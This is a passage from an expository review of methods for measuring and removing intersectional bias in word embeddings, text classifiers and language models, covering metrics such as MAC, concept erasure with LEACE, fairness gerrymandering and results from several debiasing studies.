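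They tested the method on word2vec vectors that they had trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. In these vectors, analogies paired "black" with "homeless" and "caucasian" with "servicemen". To measure bias against several groups at once, Manzini and colleagues introduced the mean average cosine score, or MAC. Despite its name, it averages cosine distances:

distance(t, a) = 1 − cos(t, a)

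Here t is a group word, such as "mosque" or "church", and a is an attribute word that should have no link with it, such as "violent". MAC averages the distances within each list of attributes, then over all lists and group words. Manzini and colleagues interpret a score closer to 1 as less bias:

| Identity | Before debiasing | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
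| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the scores moved towards 1 by statistically significant amounts. Accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell slightly in most tests, but performance on two other language tasks improved.

MAC is flawed because it never compares one group with another. If "violent" has a cosine of 0.3 with a word for Muslims and −0.3 with a word for Christians, the average distance is 1, the score of an unbiased embedding. If the cosine is 0.3 with both, MAC is 0.7, which counts as bias even though the embedding treats the two groups alike. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection in general terms and shows that MAC can miss bias.

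MAC can even get worse when debiasing succeeds. In the example with "nurse", the distances were 0.04 and 0.72 before debiasing, and both were 0.30 afterwards. The gap between "she" and "he" fell from 0.68 to zero, but MAC moved further from 1, from 0.38 to 0.30.

The rise in Manzini and colleagues' scores therefore shows that group words moved away from the attribute words on average. It doesn't show that the gaps between groups shrank, although mathematically they must have for equalised words. The table also doesn't show that the original vectors were more biased about gender than about race, since words such as "man" and "woman" may be close to most words about people.

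### Gender in the neighbourhood

Removing the gender direction changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but it hardly changes how close "nurse" is to "receptionist". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of indirect bias. In their vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remains in these neighbourhoods. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition, and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% for guessing.

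They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender of 98% of them before debiasing and 89% after. The classifier was right 97% of the time on a version of GloVe whose developers had tried to keep gender out of most of each vector during training.

Schröder and colleagues reply that words may cluster for reasons unrelated to gender. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so "nurse" and "caregiver" should be close together even in a society without stereotypes. This is a fair objection to treating every such similarity as prejudice, but it is less convincing for first names. When Gonen and Goldberg repeated the WEAT test of career and family words on the debiased vectors, women's names were still significantly closer to the family words. Whatever causes the clusters, a program that screens résumés could still learn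 to prefer words from the male cluster.

Manzini and colleagues found that such clusters also remain after removing race and religion directions, though removing more directions weakened them. One direction therefore does not hold all the information about a single identity. Subgroups would have another problem even if one direction per identity were enough.

### The part that belongs to the combination

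Take the average vectors of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Let s be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let t be 1 for Black people and −1 for white people. Any four averages can then be written as:

m(s, t) = c + s·g + t·r + s·t·e

The vector c is the overall average. The gender direction g is half the average difference between women and men, and the race direction r is half the average difference between Black and white people. The last vector, e, is the interaction. In the hiring example, the interaction was the difference between the two gender gaps. Here each gap is a vector, and e is a quarter of the difference between them.

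If e is zero, removing g and r makes all four averages equal. If e is not zero, whatever part of it lies outside the plane of g and r remains. For example, let c be zero, g = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, 1, 0) and e = (0, 0, 0.5):

| Subgroup | Before | After removing g and r |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Black men | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, −0.5) |
| White women | (1, −1, −0.5) | (0, 0, −0.5) |
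| White men | (−1, −1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

Women and men now have the same average, (0, 0, 0), and so do Black and white people, so tests for gender bias and racial bias would find none. Black women and white men are also at the same point, but they still differ from Black men and white women. A test that compares only Black women with white men would also find no bias. Guo and Caliskan's four main subgroup tests use white men as the comparison group.

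The same thing happens to individual words. In an earlier example, an emergent word had a similarity of 0.40 to Black women and 0.10 to each of the other three subgroups. If these are dot products and e is at right angles to g and r, debiasing lowers the word's similarity to Black women to 0.25 and leaves its similarity to Black men and white women at 0.10. It also raises the word's similarity to white men to 0.25, so the word now stereotypes them as strongly as it does Black women.

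This calculation assumes that researchers find g and r from balanced lists of names. In practice, words for women may mostly reflect white women, and words for Black people may mostly reflect Black men. Suppose the gender direction is the difference between white women and white men, and the race direction is the difference between Black men and white men. Removing both puts white men, white women and Black men at the same point, but Black women, the group Crenshaw wrote about, remain 1.6 units away in this example.

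A subgroup can also fare worst just because the separate effects of its identities add up, as in the example of poor disabled students. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) therefore criticises audits that report intersectional bias whenever a combination does worse than each of its identities alone. The paper notes that this criterion can also miss a real interaction, for instance when the two separate effects point in opposite directions. It recommends testing whether a subgroup's result differs from what the separate effects predict. When the effects only add up, removing g and r is enough for debiasing.

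### A direction that the parents share

One obvious remedy is to find e from the names of subgroups and remove it too. But lists of such names are short and cover few combinations. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, tried to do without them. Their method, JoSEC, looks for a single direction that lies as close as possible to the bias subspaces of all the parent identities. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the directions that span those subspaces, JoSEC chooses the vector u of length 1 that maximises:

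(u · v₁)² + (u · v₂)² + …

It then removes u in the same way as hard debiasing removes a gender direction.

Cheng, Kim and Liu used the Reddit vectors and word lists of Manzini and colleagues. They added up the MAC scores for gender, race and religion, so a total of 3 would count as unbiased:

| Method | Total | Religion | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.374 | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.623 |
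| JoSEC | 2.534 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.703 |
| Religion, then race, then gender | 2.481 | 0.937 | 0.888 | 0.656 |
| Race, then religion, then gender | 2.451 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.654 |
| Average of the subspaces | 2.391 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.657 |
| Sum of the subspaces | 2.368 | 0.900 | 0.870 | 0.598 |

JoSEC has the highest total. For comparison, Manzini and colleagues' scores for hard debiasing add up to 2.559, but these scores come from three separate embeddings, each debiased for one identity.

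Cheng, Kim and Liu attribute the poor results for the sum and the average to nonlinear relations between biases, but a scaling error is a simpler and more likely explanation. The average is the sum divided by three, so both point in the same direction, and removing either one properly would give identical vectors. The scores differ, which suggests that the researchers did not rescale the sum and the average to length 1. Without rescaling, if the three original directions are at right angles and each has length 1, the formula subtracts three times as much as it should for the sum and only a third as much for the average.

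The order of removal affects the results. Religion and race each got its highest score in the table when removed first, while race ended up slightly below its starting value when removed second. We should expect some effect of order if two directions are not at right angles. For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0), the race direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a word's vector is (1, 1), removing gender gives (0, 1). Removing race from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), so the word has a gender component again, now with the opposite sign.

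By this reasoning, however, the identity removed last should have the least bias left, whereas the MAC scores are better for the one removed first. This may be another sign that MAC doesn't measure what the method removes. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) tested removing the bias directions shared by several languages either before or after those specific to each language, and found that both orders reduced bias about equally well. Removing the whole plane of g and r at once avoids having to choose an order.

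JoSEC's greater weakness is that a direction shared by the parents can't represent an emergent stereotype that lies outside both. Any part of u at right angles to all the parent directions adds nothing to the sum that JoSEC maximises, so the best u lies in the space they span. In the earlier example, u would lie in the plane of g and r, and removing it would leave e unchanged. If researchers keep several directions for each parent, some of e may fall within their span by chance, but removing both parent subspaces completely would also remove that part. Cheng, Kim and Liu's example of an intersectional bias, "hair weaves", is the kind of stereotype their method is least able to find.

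Their evidence that the subspaces meet in a common direction is also weak. They reduced the vectors to three dimensions and drew the subspaces for pairs of identities as planes, which crossed in a line. But any two different planes through the origin cross in a line in three dimensions. In a more direct check, they built a subspace from the names of subgroups and compared it with JoSEC's direction. The match was better than for the gender or race subspace, but most similarities were close to zero. They suspect the lists of names were too small.

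On a separate test with the names and stereotypes of six subgroups, JoSEC again had the best MAC score, ahead of a method that used the subgroup names directly. Since MAC averages over all six groups, the score doesn't show whether Black women's names are still closer to the stereotype words than other names are.

Cheng, Kim and Liu also built a classifier for toxic comments on the debiased vectors. They measured how much each group's rates of false alarms and missed cases differed from the overall rates, and added up the differences. JoSEC changed the total from 1.27 to 1.22 for gender, from 0.64 to 0.66 for race and from 0.37 to 0.39 for religion. The method that used the subgroup names directly did slightly better, with changes of −0.05, −0.01 and 0.01, but no method changed any total by more than 0.05. This is roughly what one would expect, given the weak link between embedding scores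 and decisions. The measure covers only single identities, so the effect on subgroups is unknown.

### Removing the stereotype instead of the group

Another approach removes the qualities that people ascribe to groups, rather than the group directions. Kocadag and colleagues did this with warmth and competence, two scales that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. They derived a warmth direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake", and a competence direction in the same way. They then removed both directions from more than 1,600 combinations of a gender word and a race word.

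If no group's vector has a warmth or competence component, no subgroup can differ from another along those directions, however the identities interact. Removing these two directions is therefore enough for any number of identities, an advantage that Kocadag and colleagues do not discuss. But the method would not address stereotypes that have little to do with warmth or competence, such as those about hair or food.

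Kocadag and colleagues' results give little evidence about whether the debiasing works. One test ranks the groups by closeness to words for warmth and competence, before and after debiasing, and correlates the rankings. The correlations for the combined groups were all about 0.998 or higher. The researchers count this as success because the embedding has kept its structure. But if the ranking of groups by warmth has hardly changed, most of the stereotype is probably still there. The other test measures how well the vectors complete analogies, which also tests the embedding's quality rather than its bias.

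### Erasing the joint label

If researchers do have examples of every subgroup, they can remove all the differences between the subgroup averages, including e. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can use the vectors to predict a label, such as subgroup, better than it could without them if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every value of the label. A linear classifier scores each vector by multiplying its numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results, so a group's average score depends only on its average vector. If the average vectors are equal, any choice of weights gives the groups the same average score.

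Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

1. Rescale the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and the directions are uncorrelated.
2. Remove the directions that are correlated with the label.
3. Undo the rescaling.

LEACE guarantees equal averages only for the groups that its labels define. If the only label is gender, it makes the averages of women and men equal. If gender and race are two separate labels, it also makes the averages of Black and white people equal, but e can remain. Researchers can instead use one label with four values, one for each subgroup. LEACE then makes all four averages equal, which also removes e.

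For two identities, this requires removing only one more direction than removing g and r. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors by removing 17 dimensions. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

The cost rises quickly with the number of identities. Suppose that each identity has two groups:

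| Identities | Subgroups | Main directions | Directions for full removal, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 255 |
| 9 | 512 | 9 | 511 |

With k identities there are k main directions, but interactions can bring the total to 2^k − 1. Four identities can have eleven interactions, with six between pairs, four among triples and one among all four. Static embeddings commonly have 300 numbers per word, so the directions for nine identities could use up the entire space. Some interactions may be zero, but researchers would have to estimate each one to find out. With only a dozen names per subgroup, an estimated direction may consist mostly of chance differences between names, and removing it would damage the embedding for no benefit. For the same reason, equal averages for the names in the sample do not guarantee equal averages for other names.

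### Recovery within groups

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT vectors of short biographies, after which linear classifiers could no longer recover it. The accuracy of a program that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the program on the erased vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158.

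Subgroup bias may remain because the guarantee covers women and men as a whole and not, for example, female and male surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a sensitive attribute and a second label that the system needs. It proves that if the two are associated, no method can equalise the attribute's averages both overall and within each value of the second label without also destroying the linear information about that label.

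Race can be the second label. Suppose that 60% of the women in a data set are Black, compared with 40% of the men. Along some direction, Black people average 1 and white people 0, and gender makes no difference within either race. Women still average 0.6 and men 0.4. Making those two averages equal would require either a gender difference within at least one race or no difference between the races. Erasing the joint label of race and gender avoids the conflict by also removing the difference between the races. That is harmless if nobody needs that difference, but if the second label is a diagnosis, a hospital needs to keep the difference between diagnoses.

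He and colleagues tested image models, not language models, although the proof applies to vectors of any kind. In chest X-rays, they erased information about chest tubes, which are strongly associated with a collapsed lung. A test on all patients suggested that the erasure had worked, since it detected tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, tubes were still detectable. A test can miss subgroup bias in the same way. In the example with e = (0, 0, 0.5), a classifier without information about race can't distinguish women from men after debiasing, but one restricted to Black people can separate them perfectly.

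LEACE also doesn't protect against nonlinear classifiers like Gonen and Goldberg's, which can tell groups apart even when their averages are equal. Suppose half of the vectors for Black women are at 1, half are at −1, and everyone else's are at 0. Every group's average is 0, but a classifier that measures distance from 0 will pick out the Black women every time.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without destroying useful information. Later work has tried to get closer to this goal. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) erases an attribute gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost. Less was lost from the vectors of more capable models, which keep attributes more separate. Simai and Ravfogel write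 in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) that earlier nonlinear methods removed more information than linear ones but lacked formal guarantees and often made the vectors less useful. Their own method erased attributes such as gender and race with less loss than competing methods on several language models.

Even a perfect nonlinear method can leave information about subgroups if it treats each identity separately. In the example, a value of 0.5 along the third axis shows that a person is either a Black woman or a white man, even though it gives no information about gender or race alone. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in image models trained on photographs of celebrities. It compares a version of its method that treats gender and age separately with one that makes the vectors of all four combinations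 follow the same distribution. If those distributions match exactly, the vectors contain no information about gender, age or their combination.

### Several identities inside newer models

It is still unclear how much of a language model's internal representation comes from the interaction between attributes such as race and gender. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave five open models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, conversations with hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for film recommendations. For each conversation, they measured how far the hints moved the model's internal vector from its position in a neutral conversation.

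When a conversation contained hints about two identities, combining the shifts for each identity alone reproduced the conversation's shift with an average fit of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. The error was therefore about 35% as long as the shift. Using only one identity's shift gave a fit of 0.44. Most of the representation is therefore additive. The remaining error is not a direct estimate of e, because it includes variation specific to each conversation, while e is an average over many conversations.

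The recommendations were less additive than the vectors. Two kinds of hint together changed the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. The effect of one kind of hint also sometimes depended on the other, though such interactions were rare and differed between models. In Llama-3-8B, replacing hints that the user was white with hints that the user was Black raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 26 percentage points if the other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points if they suggested a man.

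Yan and colleagues then removed one identity's direction while the model was writing its answer. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of racially stereotyped films. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction in conversations about race and age reduced racially stereotyped and age-stereotyped films by similar amounts. Seven of 18 such removals, tested across three models, significantly reduced the stereotypes they targeted, and only three of those seven left the other identity's stereotypes unchanged.

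They removed one direction at a time and did not check whether a classifier could still recover the identity afterwards. A test for a remaining subgroup stereotype would have to remove the race and gender directions together and compare all four combinations of race and gender.

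## Debiasing classifiers and language models for overlapping groups

Instead of correcting vectors, researchers can train a classifier to make similar decisions for different groups. But a classifier can accept women as often as men and Black people as often as white people, yet still reject every Black woman.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Suppose that 400 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of four subgroups, and a classifier accepts only Black men and white women:

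| | Women | Men | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate tests for gender bias and racial bias would find neither, because the decisions depend entirely on the interaction between race and gender. In the earlier example with e = (0, 0, 0.5), a classifier could still make exactly these decisions after debiasing by accepting everyone whose third number is negative.

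Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study also found that common debiasing methods often satisfied fairness rules for single attributes but violated them for subgroups.

The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to subgroups as well. It can't cover every possible set of people, since any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit it to subgroups that a simple rule about protected attributes, such as race and gender, can describe. For each subgroup, they require:

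share of the population × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

Here γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Checking every subgroup is impractical when there are many attributes, because 30 yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. A rule such as "Black woman or white man" that predicts who gets rejected also describes the people the classifier treats unfairly. The prediction problem can be intractable in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning often solves it well enough.

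Their training method is a game between two programs. An Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a Learner adjusts the classifier to reduce that violation while keeping the classifier's errors as low as possible. On a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups, and the classifier still made useful predictions.

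### Small groups and the fairness rule

The rule protects small groups least because it multiplies by a group's share of the population. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out that with a tolerance of 0.01, the treatment of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate the rule. One of the measures that Boufaied and colleagues applied to language models also protects small groups least.

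The rule can also discourage data collection. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the violation is 0.01 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.007. If researchers collect more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the violation becomes 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), even though the classifier treats the group no worse than before.

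Kearns and colleagues have a reason for the weighting, since a rate based on a handful of people is mostly noise. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a test that accounts for this noise and sets a minimum accuracy for every group. An optimistic auditor assumes that a group meets the minimum unless the data show otherwise, and a pessimistic auditor assumes the opposite. With a minimum of 70%, a group of 1,000 people needs 676 correct decisions to pass the optimistic test and 724 to pass the pessimistic one. A group of 50 needs 30 and 40, so for small groups the result depends heavily on the auditor's assumption. The test doesn't require equal accuracy, so groups at 75% and 99% can both pass.

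### Removing information or constraining decisions

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to make text classifiers fairer to subgroups. The first is iterative nullspace projection, which Belrose and colleagues compared with LEACE. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict a protected attribute, then removes the direction the classifier uses by projecting the text representations onto its nullspace (the set of vectors it scores as zero). The method does not take the task into account, so it may remove information the task needs.

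The second method, constrained training, minimises the classifier's errors while keeping its true positive rate for each group close to the overall rate. In hate speech detection, the true positive rate is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier identifies as hateful.

The hate speech data consisted of about 33,000 English tweets, labeled with the author's gender, age, race and location. The other task was to tell nurses from surgeons in about 20,000 short biographies, labeled with the person's gender and whether they came from a wealthy country.

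Subramanian and colleagues defined the groups in three ways. Separate groups are defined by one attribute, such as women or white people. Joint groups specify every attribute, such as older white women in the United States. The third scheme uses every combination, including partial ones such as older women of any race and location. The hate speech data has four attributes with two values each, which gives 8 separate groups, 16 joint groups and 80 combinations. The last figure is 3^4 − 1, because each attribute can also be left open and the combination that includes everybody is excluded.

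With 80 groups, the simplest version of nullspace projection trains 80 classifiers in every round and removes all their directions. Four rounds remove 320 dimensions, which is more than many vectors have. The hate speech classifier's performance dropped sharply after four rounds.

Most of this loss seems unnecessary. The 16 joint groups determine all 80 combinations, so LEACE would need to remove at most 15 directions to equalise their averages. Nullspace projection removes more because it trains a separate classifier for each group, and the classifiers for "women" and "older women" use slightly different directions. Subramanian and colleagues instead find the principal component of all the classifiers' weights and remove only that in each round. The vectors then lose directions gradually, so researchers can stop at an acceptable compromise between accuracy and fairness. However, a stereotype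 about a single small subgroup could survive many rounds because it contributes little to the principal component.

### When average and worst-case fairness disagree

Subramanian and colleagues measured the gap between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate, across every combination of attributes. They then selected the models with the smallest average gap that gave up no more than 10% of their performance on a separate set of examples. F-score is a measure of performance that balances missed cases against false alarms:

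| Method and groups | Hate speech: F-score | Average gap | Largest gap | Occupations: F-score | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 0.102 | 0.338 | 0.955 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| Projection, separate | 0.732 | 0.076 | 0.242 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.291 |
| Projection, joint | 0.736 | 0.064 | 0.258 | 0.956 | 0.090 | 0.313 |
| Projection, every combination | 0.737 | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.904 | 0.088 | 0.224 |
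| Constraints, separate | 0.724 | 0.031 | 0.274 | 0.940 | 0.028 | 0.102 |
| Constraints, joint | 0.746 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.908 | 0.028 | 0.110 |
| Constraints, every combination | 0.715 | 0.047 | 0.150 | 0.905 | 0.035 | 0.137 |

On hate speech, separate constraints gave the smallest average gap of any method but the largest worst-case gap. Constraints on every combination reduced the worst-case gap from 0.274 to 0.150 but raised the average from 0.031 to 0.047. Subramanian and colleagues write that constraints on every combination were best on both measures, which their table contradicts.

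The two measures can disagree because an average over 80 groups hides a single bad result. If 79 groups had a gap of 0.028 and one had a gap of 0.274, the average would still be 0.031. The largest gap matters more to someone in the worst-treated group, but it is also noisier, because the test set has 5,000 tweets, or about 310 per joint group, and only the hateful ones count towards the true positive rate.

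Using subgroup labels can also make bias worse. When the researchers allowed a performance loss of only 5%, projection with every combination raised the largest gap on hate speech from 0.338 without debiasing to 0.453.

On occupations, separate constraints did best. They matched the joint constraints' average gap, with the smallest worst-case gap and a higher F-score. A likely reason is that some subgroups were tiny. Only 2.5% of the nurses came from less wealthy countries, and 13% of all nurses were men. If half of the 13,000 training biographies were about nurses and the two attributes were unrelated, only about 21 would describe male nurses from less wealthy countries. A constraint based on so few people may not carry over to new biographies.

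Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, cite this study as evidence that debiasing for separate groups is prone to gerrymandering. The study's worst-case results for constrained training on hate speech support this claim, but its occupation results do not. They also note that few studies had tried to debias language systems for subgroups.

### Gender debiasing when identities combine

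Lalor, Yang and colleagues tested whether debiasing for gender still helps when gender combines with other identities in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (2022). They used ten tasks from five data sets. Four tasks used survey answers to predict anxiety, health literacy, numeracy and trust in doctors, and four predicted personality traits. The other two were detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of patients' posts about drugs. The data covered up to five identities: gender, race, age, income and education.

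They debiased GloVe vectors with iterative nullspace projection. For BERT and RoBERTa, their main method retrained the model until gendered words and stereotyped words had vectors at right angles. Their measure of fairness was a ratio of ratios:

adjusted ratio = (predicted rate in the disadvantaged group / predicted rate in the advantaged group) ÷ (true rate in the disadvantaged group / true rate in the advantaged group)

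A value of 1 means that the predictions reproduce the real ratio between the groups. These are BERT's values before and after debiasing, for the six tasks with all five identities:

| Task | Gender alone | Three identities | Five identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 1.21 → 1.19 | 2.46 → 2.50 | 3.23 → 3.04 |
| Literacy | 1.01 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Extraversion | 0.93 → 0.94 | 1.46 → 1.46 | 1.58 → 1.65 |
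| Emotional stability | 1.11 → 1.10 | 1.24 → 1.29 | 1.31 → 1.37 |
| Anxiety | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.89 → 1.11 | 1.04 → 1.08 |
| Trust in doctors | 1.03 → 1.03 | 1.09 → 1.11 | 1.09 → 1.06 |

Debiasing made little difference. With five identities, it moved three of the ratios closer to 1 and three further away. Two alternatives gave similar results on the survey tasks. One adds sentences with the genders swapped, and the other, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the model during training. All of these methods target gender, so the study shows that gender debiasing doesn't fix subgroup bias, but it doesn't test whether subgroup debiasing would.

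In most of these tasks, the ratio moved further from 1 as identities were added. Lalor and colleagues compared opposites, such as older women with younger men, so the separate effects of each identity could produce this pattern without any interaction, as with Gupta and colleagues' student profiles. If each of five identities multiplied the ratio by 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 2.5. Comparing opposites also misses fairness gerrymandering, as in the loan example, where Black women and white men have the same acceptance rate.

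Lalor and colleagues interpret the numeracy result as three positive predictions for the disadvantaged group for every one for the advantaged group, but the adjusted ratio also depends on how many people in each group actually have high numeracy. If 20% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group had high numeracy, a model that predicted it equally often for both would get an adjusted ratio of 3.

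They also conclude that GloVe shows more bias, partly because of ratios as high as 45. Some of these values are probably artefacts. For both extraversion and emotional stability, the GloVe model has exactly the same ratios and no F-score. This would be expected if the model never made a positive prediction and the ratios came only from the true rates and a small correction for zeros.

Their second measure, the largest gap between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, can detect gerrymandering. It often grew three- to tenfold as identities were added. Some of that growth is expected, because the maximum over many small groups tends to rise by chance.

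### Changing a language model's data or prompts

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence about a group with the group changed, for example from "he" to "she". If the text states both race and gender, swapping only the gender can remove an interaction between the two. Suppose "loud" appears in 40 of 100 sentences about Black women and in 10 of 100 about each of the other three subgroups. After gender swapping, it appears in 25% of sentences about Black women and Black men, and in 10% about white women and white men. The gender gap within each race is now zero, so the interaction is zero too. But half of the stereotype about Black women has passed to Black men. Swapping race as well would give all four subgroups 17.5%. Neither swap works if the text only hints at a person's race.

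*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) tested counterfactual data on Llama and Qwen models. Some benchmark scores improved, but several of these gains shrank or disappeared in further comparisons. Some models also overcorrected for gender. The results do not cover subgroups.

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) does report subgroup results before and after debiasing. The method uses explanations from the models themselves to make the people in their stories more varied. The study covered men and women from four ethnic groups, and a score of 1 means that a subgroup appears as often as parity requires:

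| Model | Lowest and highest score before | Lowest and highest score after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 and 1.80 | 0.70 and 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 and 1.80 | 0.85 and 1.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 and 2.00 | 0.63 and 1.80 |

GPT-4 Turbo's lowest score fell slightly, so not every subgroup benefited. The paper's rank tests are consistent with this. Llama's test statistic was 36, the maximum for eight subgroups, which means that all eight moved towards parity. Claude and GPT-4 Turbo both had 26, and their p-values are consistent with one subgroup not changing and another moving slightly away from parity. The score measures how often a subgroup appears, not how the stories portray it.

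Another approach is to ask a model the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer, a method called majority voting. In *Prompt Fairness* (2025), the model OpenThinker2-7B was least accurate for Black women, and its answers for them changed most with the wording. Majority voting made the answers more consistent across the four combinations of race and gender, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

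Employers could also change the text that a model reads. In the job advertisement experiment from *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, coded exclusionary wording lowered scores by 0.73 points out of 10 even without a racial label. More inclusive advertisements could therefore help all applicants, though they would not remove the model's own bias.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that debiasing a language model for one kind of identity can increase its bias about another, and that it made the models less useful overall in most runs. The study did not examine combinations of identities. Results for single identities can hide similar trade-offs between subgroups. In a test of Claude 3.5 from *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding the label "White" to texts about gender lowered the F-score by 0.118, while adding "Black"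 raised it by 0.170. These changes average to an increase of only 0.026.

### Preference training and hiring

Developers train most chatbots further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined how this training affects hiring decisions. They tested 29 models, including ten pairs of the same model before and after the training, on 177 occupations.

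In those pairs, the training increased women's advantage by 396%, Black candidates' advantage by 413%, and disabled candidates' penalty by 152%. The percentages are large because the original effects were small. By these figures, women's advantage rose from about 3% to 13%, Black candidates' advantage from about 2% to 10%, and disabled candidates' penalty from about 3% to 8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the training data. In the safety data for Olmo 3, an open model, 4.6% of the examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that argue for equal treatment are 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

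Part of the change may have little to do with identity. Before the training, the models hardly responded to qualifications. The training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, which made the models more sensitive to nearly everything in a profile. Gender and race gained only a little weight compared with qualifications, and disability lost some.

The study found no significant interactions between race, gender and disability, before or after the training. If the effects simply combine, the average results for all the trained models imply that employers using them would select disabled Black women about 14% more often than white men without a disability, and disabled white men about 6% less often. The same training helped some groups and harmed another, but the harm came from disability alone rather than a particular combination.

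### Steering a model's internal vectors

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal vectors as it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used steering to reduce six models' preference for standard American English over African American English. Steering did better than prompting and a light form of fine-tuning on every bias measure, but one measure of the preference fell by only 7% to 21%. The study treats dialect as a single identity, so it doesn't show whether the bias or the improvement differs between women and men who use it.

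*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) includes tasks that combine two identities. In one set of tests, the effects of steering ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 on a task about race and gender and from 0.00 to 0.06 on a task about race and class, depending on the model and the version of the method. The version that worked best on race and gender in a DeepSeek model, with an effect of 0.11, had no effect on race and class. Each figure is an average over a whole task, so gains for Black women could hide losses for Black men.

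### Whether equal scores are enough

Some critics argue that even perfect parity between subgroups would not be intersectional fairness. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that intersectionality is mainly about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together, whereas subgroup parity treats race and gender as mere attributes. If a face recognition system fails on Black women because its developers trained it mostly on pictures of white people and men, equalising the error rates doesn't change how companies hire developers or collect pictures.

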